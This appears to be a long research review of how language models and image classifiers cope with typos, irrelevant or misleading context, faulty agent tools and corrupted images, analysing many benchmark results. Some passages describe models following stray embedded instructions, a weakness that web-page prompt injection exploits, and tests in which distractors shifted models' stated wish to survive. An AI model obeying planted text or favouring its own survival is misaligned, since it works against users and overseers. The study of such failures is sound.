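Numbers are a special case because a wrong number looks as valid as the right one. A swap that turns 15 into 51 leaves an ordinary number that the tokenizer need not break up. In the lemonade problem from the first section, the rest of the text shows that "lemonafe" should be "lemonade", but nothing else gives the number of cups. Swaps that hit a number more than doubled the failure rate in the previous section's analysis, so the strongest cause of failure there need not involve fragmentation. Part of that increase comes from the flaw in the test, also described in that section.

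The clearest evidence that location matters comes from Zhu and colleagues, who used problems with an added irrelevant sentence. They put swaps either in the text needed for the answer or in an irrelevant stretch of the same length. Across four models, swaps in the relevant text lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while swaps in the irrelevant text lowered it by 2.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. Broken tokens drew attention in both cases, so the difference came from what the typos damaged. The experiment does not separate the effect of altered numbers from that of broken words.

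### How models repair broken words

Models can read words split into letters, so they must put the words back together somewhere. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for where this happens. They gave three models correctly spelled questions in single-character tokens and compared the internal values at each layer with the embeddings of every token in the vocabulary. They counted a word such as "natural" as recovered if its token was among the five closest matches anywhere in the text. The table gives results for a set of easy science questions.

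| Model | Tokens recovered at the best layer | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.9% | 35.8 points |

The models do recover words, but the number they recover does not predict how well they answer. Timing explains part of this. Gemma recovered most words in its early layers. Llama recovered only about a quarter early and most of the rest in its later layers, which may be too late to use them. It is unclear why Qwen recovered the fewest words but lost the least accuracy. It may represent words in a form that this method does not detect.

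Two interventions suggest that the models use the rebuilt words. When Yang and colleagues removed the part of the internal values that pointed towards the recovered word, accuracy dropped sharply if the removal began in the early layers and hardly at all if it began in the late ones. Preventing the letters of a word from attending to one another in the first five layers also reduced recovery. Larger models recovered words much better than smaller ones in the same family. On the same questions, single-character tokens lowered the scores of Qwen2.5 models by 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion.

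The letters in those experiments were all correct. To study misspellings, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for parts of a model that become especially active when the input contains typos. They conclude that units in the early or late layers can correct a word from its immediate surroundings, while units in the middle layers are mainly responsible for corrections that depend on the wider context. The same units also help with ordinary text, so the model has no separate spelling checker.

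Measuring how much typos change a model's internal values is harder. Chan and colleagues compared GPT-2's values for clean and noisy texts layer by layer. Random characters and keyboard typos left the least similarity, while shuffling a stretch of tokens left much more. But their method compares tokens by position. If a typo early in the text adds two tokens, the fortieth token of the noisy text corresponds to the thirty-eighth of the clean one, and the measured similarity falls even if the model has processed every word correctly. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. One of their tests puts clean values back into single attention heads to see how far the output recovers. It avoids the problem by using only noise that keeps the number of tokens the same, which excludes typos.

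### Silent and written repair

Models also repair text in their written output. Zhuo and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B wrote out a corrected version of almost every shuffled or mistyped problem before solving it, except when the typos were very heavy. They then told the model either to always rewrite the problem or to never rewrite it.

| Noise | No instruction | Told to rewrite | Told not to rewrite |
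|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of words shuffled | 71.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% |
| 70% of words shuffled | 51.3% | 51.8% | 43.1% |
| All words shuffled | 40.7% | 34.5% | 35.0% |
| Heavy typos in 30% of words | 48.2% | 48.7% | 47.6% |

Rewriting helped by 7 to 9 points with moderate shuffling and made no clear difference with typos. The model kept most of its accuracy even when told not to rewrite, so it seems to do most of the repair without writing it out. The written corrections support this, because the model writes each corrected word in normal tokens rather than letter by letter. It has evidently identified the word before it starts to write. When correctly spelled text was split into single-character tokens, the models did not mention anything unusual.

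Zheng and colleagues suggest why some models answer such input sensibly and others don't. Base models, trained only to continue text, seem to treat an unusual split as bad spelling and imitate it. One began its reply with "I aam glade tio hear". Models further trained on instructions and answers reply in normal English, because the style of the question no longer determines the style of the reply. This further training affects fluency more than understanding, which may be why Zhao and colleagues' multilingual study, described earlier, found that instruction tuning did not reduce the accuracy lost to typos.

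### Do models without subword tokens avoid the problem?

A model that reads single characters or bytes has no multi-character tokens to break, so a wrong letter changes one unit of its input and leaves the units around it intact. Tao and colleagues tested this with CANINE, a character-level encoder, which they trained the same way as three encoders with ordinary tokenizers. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score on judging how similar two sentences are, while the others kept 49% to 55%. All four kept 85% to 90% when words were missing, so CANINE's advantage was specific to wrong letters.

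Korean models show the same tendency. *KOMBO* (2026) compared models that split text into whole characters, the letters within them, or larger units. Each model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. As the typo rate rose to 40%, performance declined gradually for the models with small units, while those with larger units were highly vulnerable.

Making a model less sensitive to typos may not require giving up the tokenizer. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) kept the GPT-2 tokenizer but built each token's embedding from the bytes it contains, so tokens with similar spelling have similar embeddings. In 110 pairs of prompts with a single typo, a model of 124 million parameters was less sensitive to the typos with these embeddings than with ordinary ones. The model is tiny by current standards, but typos broke words into the same pieces with both kinds of embedding. The result therefore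 suggests that breaking words into different pieces does harm partly because ordinary embeddings contain so little information about the spelling those pieces share with the original word.

Small units reduce the damage from wrong letters but do not eliminate it. CANINE still lost 30% of its score, and Belinkov and Bisk showed in 2018 that misspellings also disrupt character-level translation systems. If a writer types 51 instead of 15, a byte-level model would still process it as 51. None of these experiments tests a large byte-level chatbot on the arithmetic and general-knowledge questions used for other models, so the size of the benefit in everyday use is unknown.

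## How well do language models ignore irrelevant or misleading text?

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, tested how adding one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems affects models' answers. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. The altered version adds that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age, which doesn't affect the answer.

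Shi and colleagues started from 100 fairly easy GSM8K problems and used templates to produce 58,052 altered versions, each with an added sentence irrelevant to the solution. The sentence could be on or off topic, could mention a relative of someone in the problem or a stranger, and could contain a number close in size to those in the problem or very different from them. They tested Codex and GPT-3.5, two OpenAI models from 2022. With step-by-step prompting, Codex solved 95 of the 100 original problems. But of the original problems that a model could solve, it solved every altered version of no more than 18%.

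The 18% comes from a strict measure that counts a problem as failed if the model fails any version of it. A model with an independent 96% chance of solving each of 40 versions would solve all 40 only about 20% of the time. The models could also usually find the right solution. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each altered problem, at least one was right 99.7% of the time, and lucky guesses are rare when the answer can be any number.

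The size of the added number made no notable difference. Sentences that shared words with the problem had a different effect from sentences that did not, which suggested early on that a distractor's content matters more than its presence.

### Four kinds of distractor in AntIF

Templates produce repetitive sentences, so for AntIF, Luo and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a distractor for each question and its background passage. GPT-4 then checked that each distractor was of the intended kind, was plausible, was likely to distract and did not give away the answer. Items then had to pass the GPT-4 answer check described in the first section. The finished set has 4,955 items: 1,321 in arithmetic, 1,528 in general knowledge, 939 in medicine, 807 in science and 360 in law.

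"Spelling interference", one of the four kinds of distractor described in the first section, adds a sentence about something whose name resembles one in the question, such as Tefal in a question about Teflon. The term is confusing because the question and passage remain correctly spelled. It tests whether a model confuses two names, not how well it handles typing errors.

The table gives clean accuracy on arithmetic problems and the accuracy drop for each kind of distractor, in percentage points.

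| Model | Clean | Look-alike name | False rumour | Same-type thing | Irrelevant numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.7 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.3 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.8 | 5.2 | 12.5 | 7.7 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 16.1 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.5 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 12.5 | 28.2 |
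| Mistral-7B | 43.1 | 11.7 | 16.1 | 18.1 | 24.2 |
| Average | 75.9 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 11.5 | 22.8 |

Irrelevant numbers did the most harm to every model. In one error that Luo and colleagues describe, Mistral-7B started correctly when working out how many boys were in each class, but then included the numbers of left-handed students and twins in the calculation. *Cutting Through the Noise* (Anantheswaran et al., 2025) found that irrelevant numbers cut scores on another set of arithmetic problems by about 26% on average. The comparable drop in AntIF, 22.8 points, is 30% of the average clean score.

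Up to 8.5 points of this 22.8-point loss could come from distractors that really changed the answer, since human reviewers accepted 91.5% of the numerical distractors. The smaller differences are less certain because all the published percentages are consistent with a test of 248 questions, which is too few to distinguish a 5-point drop from an 8-point drop for a single model.

The answer check also removed items that GPT-4 answered wrongly because of the distractor, so a model of similar ability would score close to 100% on the remaining items. AntIF can compare weaker models, but it shows little about how often distractors mislead a strong model.

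### Larger models and stacked distractors

The two models with 70 billion parameters or more lost 8.9 points on average across the four kinds of distractor, while the five with 7 to 9 billion lost 14.3. The two Qwen2.5 models make the clearest comparison because their clean scores differ by less than a point. With distractors, the 72B model averaged 73.0% and the 7B model 66.6%. Luo and colleagues also tested the sizes in between and found that nearly all the improvement came between 7 and 32 billion parameters.

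Luo and colleagues then put several distractors into the same problem. With all four kinds at once, accuracy fell to 58.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 16.9% for Mistral-7B. Chance could explain why these scores are lower than with numbers alone, a drop that Luo and colleagues point out, because the differences are only 1.6 and 2.0 points, or four and five questions out of 248. If the separate losses had added up, Qwen2.5-7B would have fallen to 22%, so the different distractors seem to have caused the model to fail largely on the same problems.

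### Uncertain answers are the easiest to overturn

Look-alike names did more damage outside arithmetic. Luo and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 11 billion parameters and measured the interference error rate, the share of originally correct answers that turned wrong. For look-alike names, the rate averaged 14% in law, 20% in general knowledge, 28% in science and 42% in medicine. Rumours did more harm than look-alike names only in science, where the rate for rumours was 34%. Luo and colleagues attribute the effect of look-alike names to the specialist terms in these fields.

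Uncertainty is another possible explanation. Small models probably answer many medical questions with little confidence, and almost any change to the input can alter such an answer. The rerun experiment with Mistral-7B, explained in the second section, supports this. On the arithmetic problems, distractors overturned 35% of the answers that were right in all five clean runs and 56% of those that were right in only some. For HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, the figures were 26% and 64%. Part of this gap would have appeared without any distractor, but the gap still suggests that the figures for medicine reflect weak knowledge as well as distractibility.

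Distractors can also keep a model from answering a question even when it rejects them as false. In one case, Mistral-7B identified a rumour about a book as a rumour and refuted it, but never gave the requested title.

### Is the added sentence really irrelevant?

In a 2024 experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added a statement that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer to arithmetic problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. They took such results as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) objects that people rarely put a number into an arithmetic problem for no reason, so a model that uses it may be making a sensible guess about what the writer meant.

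Apple did not release those problems, so the replication used 945 new ones, with distractors written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 answered them, and their scores dropped by almost the same amount as in the original experiment. GPT-5.5 then classified the distractors as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and labeled only 117 truly irrelevant. On those 117, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points.

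In one rejected distractor, three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", so a careful person might well subtract three points. One distractor that passed was about a discount on orders of 50 or more, in a problem about a smaller order.

This is good evidence that ambiguity caused most of the drop, but the filter may also have made the test too easy. GPT-5.5 is itself a language model, so a distractor that would mislead a language model is more likely to look ambiguous to it. Claude Opus kept 36% of the distractors, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the two models often disagreed about individual cases. The drop was still indistinguishable from zero with the distractors Opus kept, but a test of 117 questions could easily miss a real loss of three or four points. Human judges would be a better check.

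The objection applies less to AntIF. In the lemonade problem, the iced tea that Patrick's friend sells clearly doesn't affect Patrick's earnings, and people reviewed a large sample of the distractors. The models that lost 20 to 30 points on AntIF were also mostly much smaller than the three in the replication. The two results are consistent if small models from 2024 often used clearly irrelevant numbers, while the strongest models of early 2026 mostly use only numbers that might be relevant.

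Context can also help when it does not contain the answer. In an example from *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B tended to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football". When the sentence "In Russia, the primary language is Russian" came first, its top choices included "Spanish". The paper also found that unrelated sentences and random tokens slightly lowered the score of the correct answer in every model tested except the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. A model that ignored everything outside the question would avoid this small loss but would also miss useful hints.

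### Retrieved documents, old chats and tailored distractors

Many applications now give a model far more than one stray sentence. A search system may supply documents along with the question, and an assistant's input may still include an old conversation. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) built NoisyBench to imitate these situations. It combines 11 existing test sets covering reasoning, the use of software tools, alignment (here, social bias and attitudes such as a wish to survive) and questions about supplied documents. Each of the 2,766 items has four versions: clean, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a distractor that a language model wrote for that question.

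Lee and colleagues report that performance fell by up to 80%. That figure depends on how they averaged the 11 scores. They used the harmonic mean, which divides 11 by the sum of the scores' reciprocals:

H = 11 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₁).

A very low score can dominate a harmonic mean because its reciprocal is very large. With tailored distractors, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 0.8% on a tool-use test that simulates customer service in a shop, down from an already low 10.2% without distractors. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, while the other ten reciprocals add up to only 0.49. The harmonic mean of the 11 scores therefore fell by 80.6%, from 32.4 to 6.3, while the ordinary mean fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

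The next table shows how much each of the seven models' ordinary mean falls, as a share of its clean mean, alongside the published harmonic figure.

| Model | Clean mean | Random document | Random chat | Tailored distractor | Tailored, harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 8% | 16% | 29% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.8 | 15% | 13% | 25% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 13% | 19% | 21% | 30% |
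| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 8% | 17% | 26% | 35% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 63.5 | 14% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 62.7 | 22% | 18% | 36% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 25% | 23% | 45% | 81% |

The losses are still large. Lee and colleagues stress that a strong clean score does not guarantee robustness. Among the top four models, the one with the best clean score lost the most to tailored distractors, but all four lost a smaller share than the three weaker models.

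The averages also combine different effects. With tailored distractors, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84% to 33% on MultihopRAG, where it had to combine facts from supplied documents, and from 75% to 25% on the shop test. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, it fell only from 88% to 83%. A false document can supply a competing answer to a question about documents, whereas a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it. But DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern, losing 35 points on the AIME problems and only 7 on MultihopRAG.

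Tailored distractors may also make the original answer incorrect. Lee and colleagues describe a filter for distractors that help with the question, which removed 2.7% of the data. But if a distractor contradicts a genuine document, a reader with no reason to trust one over the other could not tell which was right.

### Does random text make a model misaligned?

Lee and colleagues also conclude that random distractors are enough to make models misaligned, but their results table shows that the large drops they cite as their main evidence came from tailored distractors. These drops were on BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on social stereotypes when it answers questions about people. With tailored distractors, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.0% to 33.7%. With a random document, the two models scored 90% and 87%, and with a random chat, 84% and 85%.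 Random text therefore lowered their scores by 4 to 10 points, far less than the 33 and 59 points in the conclusion.

Two other tests, on a model's view of itself and its wish to survive, support the claim better. A random chat lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the survival questions from 84% to 54%, and a random document lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 85% to 50%. DeepSeek-R1 kept its perfect score on both tests with random documents. These questions generally offer two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The unrelated text may have confused the models about the question without giving them a stronger wish to survive. Telling which happened would require reading their replies.

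### Remarks that look like instructions

Documents often contain notes meant for someone else, such as "(revise this paragraph)" in a draft or "Output as JSON" copied from a program's menu. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow such notes by mistake. Each item in its test set, DistractionIF, has one real instruction, such as to translate a text, and three stray remarks in that text. The remarks are not attacks, but attackers exploit the same weakness when they plant commands in web pages.

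To pass an item, a model had to follow the real instruction, ignore all three remarks and keep the right format. GPT-4o judged the outputs, and the researchers checked 200 judgments per model by hand. Among the Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off, the smallest did best. The 0.6B model passed 66% of items, the 8B model 59% and the 235B model 38%.

Su and colleagues suggest that large models read too much into the text, working out which part is the real body and which parts are requests, and then carrying out the requests instead of translating them. The scoring may partly explain the trend, since the criteria cover only whether the model carried out the instruction, not how well, so a clumsy translation of everything, including the stray remarks, can pass. The trend also does not extend to all large models. Commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro generally did better, though none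 was fully robust.

To explain the trend, Su and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. For 131 items on which the 235B model had failed completely, they compared the perplexity of its bad outputs with that of correct outputs written by Gemini 3 Pro. The bad outputs had 2.24 times the perplexity of the correct ones when measured with the 0.6B model, but only 1.30 times when measured with the 32B model. Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are less able to tell the two apart.

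The bad outputs all came from the largest Qwen3 model, and a 32B Qwen3 model probably writes more like it than a 0.6B model does. This similarity could be a simpler explanation for why the ratio shrinks with size, even if the models were equally good at recognising stray instructions. Using bad outputs from an unrelated model would remove this problem.

### Faulty tools and unclear users

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling software tools and often talking to a user. Errors can enter at any step. For *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied logs of real interactions to find common errors, then had a language model add similar ones to existing tests. The user errors included vague, contradictory and rambling instructions, and the tool errors included failed calls, missing data, false information and unnecessary material. The models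 lost 20.8% of their scores on average.

In τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service, faulty tools lowered the models' scores by about 35% on average, and unclear users lowered them by about 11%. Wang and colleagues explain that a model can often guess what a user meant but has no other way to learn what a tool should have returned. Failed calls were the most damaging tool errors, while unnecessary material had a relatively mild effect. Most of the loss therefore probably came from missing or false information, so these results do not show that agents are bad at ignoring irrelevant text.

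Wang and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the prompt for their noise generator to do as much damage as possible to a reference agent (they give OpenAI's o3 as an example) while keeping the task solvable, then used the same prompt for every model. By the distinction in the first section, this is partly an attack, and everyday errors may do less harm. Surprisingly, o3 lost the smallest share of its τ²-bench score to tool errors, 19%.

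For most models, noise in the middle of a task did more harm than noise near the beginning or end. Wang and colleagues suggest that models readily accept new information as fact in the middle of a task, whereas they are more cautious early on and have few choices left towards the end.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Lee and colleagues think that when a model writes out its reasoning, the added chances to use an irrelevant sentence outweigh the added chances to notice that it is irrelevant. They sorted the items in NoisyBench by how similar the distractor was to the question. As similarity rose, the models wrote longer chains of reasoning and got fewer answers right. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, so the amount of text does not explain the extra reasoning.

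This does not show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. The most similar distractors were presumably mostly the tailored ones, which were designed to mislead, and a confusing item can make a model reason for longer and fail more often. Lee and colleagues' study of attention has the same weakness. Qwen3-4B-Thinking attended more to distractors in problems it got wrong, but this could have caused the errors or resulted from the model's confusion.

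Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off is a better test. Wang and colleagues did this for several models and concluded that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related. They add that reasoning models were less robust in most scenarios because they built elaborate arguments around the noise. Their τ²-bench scores for tool errors suggest otherwise.

| Model | Standard: clean → noisy | Share lost | Reasoning: clean → noisy | Share lost |
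|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 57 → 34 | 40% | 87 → 56 | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71 → 48 | 32% | 73 → 57 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 → 41 | 37% | 69 → 46 | 33% |
| GLM-4.6 | 74 → 48 | 35% | 75 → 56 | 25% |
| GLM-4.5 | 62 → 42 | 32% | 70 → 49 | 30% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 51 → 31 | 39% | 63 → 40 | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59 → 37 | 37% | 60 → 37 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56 → 31 | 45% | 58 → 31 | 47% |

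Six of the eight models lost a smaller share of their score with reasoning than without it, and none scored lower on the noisy tasks when using reasoning. But the drop in points was larger with reasoning for five of the eight, because reasoning also raised most of the clean scores. In the search tasks, where a model has to find facts to answer a question, reasoning did not consistently change the share lost.

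In DistractionIF, reasoning lowered the pass rate of Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters that use all of them for every token. It raised the pass rate of the three Qwen3 models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, including the one with 235 billion. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this design from that of model size.

Of the seven models in AntIF, only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained for long reasoning. It had the highest clean score but lost 28 points when irrelevant numbers were added, a larger drop than Qwen2.5-7B's. Luo and colleagues limited every answer to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off some of its longer calculations before it reached an answer.

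More reasoning seems to help agents recover from bad tool outputs, but to hurt some models when the text contains something that looks like a request. These results do not support the general claim that more reasoning makes distraction worse.

### Why ignoring text differs from decoding it

Distracting text, unlike typing errors, leaves the words that a model needs intact, but the model still has to select which parts of the input to use. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this selection in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* They used artificial arithmetic problems and controlled exactly how each irrelevant fact connected to the rest of the problem. The irrelevant facts affected both the model's choice of steps and the accuracy of its arithmetic.

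Zhu and colleagues' experiment with "um" and "you know" showed that extra words by themselves do little harm. Fillers contain nothing that a model could mistake for part of the problem. A model could make that mistake with irrelevant numbers in an arithmetic problem or a false document in a question about documents, and these were among the most harmful distractors in these studies.

Greater ability also affects the two tasks differently. With reasoning mode off in both tests, the largest Qwen3 model did far better than the smallest in the scrambling experiment described earlier, but the smallest did better when the text contained stray instructions. A larger model recognizes more words and can use more of the context to work out a misspelled one. The same skill at finding meaning in a text can lead it to follow instructions that were not meant for it.

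A model can also often check a spelling correction more easily than a decision about relevance. If it reads "lemonafe" as "lemonade", the rest of the sentence makes sense, which confirms the guess. But if it wrongly adds the friend's iced tea to Patrick's earnings, every step of the arithmetic can still be correct, and the total of $72 looks as plausible as $42.

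## How do image classifiers cope with corrupted photographs?

By 2017, image classifiers appeared to be better than people at naming the object in a photograph. On ImageNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, a leading network left the right category out of its five best guesses for 3.57% of pictures, compared with 5.1% for people. Those pictures were mostly clear. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) tested whether networks kept this advantage when pictures were blurred or grainy.

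Dodge and Karam chose ten dog breeds, because similar categories are hard to tell apart, and recruited 15 people online. People averaged 92.9% accuracy on clean pictures, about the same as the three networks. On distorted pictures, people did much better, even after the networks had further training on the same type of distortion. The heaviest noise was about twice as strong as the heaviest in ImageNet-C. Blur reduced people's accuracy more than noise did, while the reverse was true for the networks.

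The scoring may have favoured people slightly. Each picture appeared first at its heaviest distortion, and anyone who named the breed correctly got credit for all the milder versions too. Someone who made a new guess at each of the five levels, with a 10% chance of being right each time, would therefore get credit at the mildest level 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Before the extra training, the networks gave the same one or two breeds for most heavily distorted pictures, so they had less chance of a lucky guess.

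*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem and still found that people did better than networks. The study collected 82,880 judgments in a laboratory, using 12 kinds of image change and 16 everyday categories such as "dog" and "chair". People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds. They were about as accurate as three well-known networks on grey or recoloured pictures, and more accurate on everything else, by a wide margin for noise, blur and rotation. With strong noise, one of the networks, ResNet-152, labelled almost every picture a bottle.

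When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network from scratch on any one of these distortions, it beat people on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. Even a network trained on eight distortions scored only 11% to 14% on a type of noise missing from its training, compared with 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

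### What ImageNet-C found

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C to test networks on corruptions they had not seen in training. The benchmark applies 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, producing 3.75 million test images. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four of blur, four weather and lighting effects, and four digital changes such as JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these 15, and supplied four others, including speckle noise and lens spatter, for tuning a method before the test.

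The table compares the error rates of AlexNet (2012) and ResNet-50 (2015), in per cent, averaged over the five severities. The ResNet-50 figures for corrupted images are calculated from AlexNet's error rates and the published ratios of ResNet-50's errors to AlexNet's.

| Images | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.5 | 23.9 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 32 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 47 |
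| Fog | 81.9 | 54 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 62 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 74 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 71 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 78.9 | 61 |

Corruption added 35 percentage points to AlexNet's error rate and 37 to ResNet-50's, so ResNet-50's advantage on corrupted photographs came mainly from its higher accuracy on clean ones. Fog and brightness changes raised ResNet-50's error rate less than AlexNet's, but JPEG compression and glass blur raised it more.

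Even in 2019, better accuracy on clean images did not explain every gain on corrupted ones. ResNeXt-50, a redesigned ResNet-50, had an error rate on clean images only one percentage point lower than the original's, but its mean corruption error was 68.2%, compared with 76.7% for ResNet-50. The larger ResNeXt-101 reached 62.2%. DINOv2, which Meta trained on 142 million images and released in 2023, later reached 28.2%.

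### How far the gap with people had closed by 2021

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The study kept the brief viewing time and added sketches, silhouettes and other images that lack ordinary texture. The best models now beat people on 12 of the 17 sets, including uniform noise, low contrast and rotation. People still did better on blurred images, sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, and images whose shape and texture belong to different objects.

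More training data made the biggest difference. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images beat a newer design, the vision transformer, trained on about one million. One network trained on 300 million images outperformed people by a large margin overall. The comparison was somewhat unfair to people. They might have done better with more than 200 milliseconds to view each image, and some models' training data probably included grey or low-contrast pictures.

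Similar accuracy did not mean similar mistakes. To compare mistakes, Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of images that two observers both get right or both get wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. For example, if a person and a model each get 80% right, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is 0.08/0.32 = 0.25. A κ of 1 would mean they fail on exactly the same images.

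On most sets, the models agreed with one another much more than with people. This agreement seems to come more from the training data than from the design. On sketches, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two different networks trained on ImageNet, had a κ of 0.74. Two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of various paintings, had a κ of only 0.44. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts.

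### Texture and fine detail

One such shortcut is to recognise an object by its surface texture. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched one of the two categories, people went by shape 96% of the time and ResNet-50 did so 22% of the time. Noise and blur damage fine texture before they hide an outline, so relying on texture could explain why networks failed where people did not.

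Training on repainted photographs, in which texture no longer identifies the object, raised ResNet-50's share of shape choices to 81%. Adding such pictures to the ordinary ones lowered its mean corruption error from 76.7% to 69.3%. This fits the texture account but doesn't show that relying more on shape caused the improvement. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the effect of shape bias from that of varied styles. They concluded that the variety of styles made the network more robust, with shape bias a by-product. In the 2021 comparison with people, networks trained more strongly to resist adversarial attacks relied more on shape but did worse on random distortions, which also counts against a simple link between shape bias and robustness.

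Another explanation involves spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness changes across a picture. Fur and grain are high-frequency detail, while a gradual shift from bright sky to dark ground is low-frequency. Blur weakens high frequencies. If a row of pixels alternates between 0 and 255, the three-pixel average from the first section turns it into a row alternating between 170 and 85. Only a third of the contrast is left, and the light and dark pixels have swapped places. The same average would change a stripe 30 pixels wide only at its edges.

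Noise adds false detail to an image without removing the real detail. At ImageNet-C's strongest setting, the random change to a pixel has a standard deviation of 0.38. Over a patch of 100 pixels, the changes mostly cancel out, and their average has a standard deviation of about 0.04. A network that relies on large shapes can therefore average the noise away, but one that relies on fine texture also responds to the false detail. This may be why Dodge and Karam's networks handled noise worse than blur.

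In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) removed the low frequencies from ImageNet photographs, leaving only fine detail that people could hardly see. A network trained on these images still classified more than half correctly. Training on noisy images made networks rely less on high frequencies. These networks coped better with noise and blur but worse with fog and lowered contrast, which mainly affect low frequencies.

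### Why errors under noise imply adversarial examples

A classifier that makes occasional mistakes under random noise usually has adversarial examples very close to its clean images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) derived this link in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each colour value, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the point in a random direction by about 0.1 × √150,528, or 39 units.

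Suppose that a classifier labels a photograph correctly but gets 1% of its noisy copies wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat near the photograph, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. One draw in 100 exceeds 2.33 standard deviations, so the distance to the boundary is

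d = −s · Φ⁻¹(μ) = 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23,

where μ is the error rate under noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary needs a change only about 1/170 the size of the typical random one. Spread evenly over the image, it would alter each colour value by about 0.15 of one brightness step out of 255.

Real boundaries can be curved, but a theorem about the normal distribution guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. The theorem gives no such guarantee for the clean photograph, so Ford and colleagues measured the distances in trained networks and found them close to the flat-boundary prediction.

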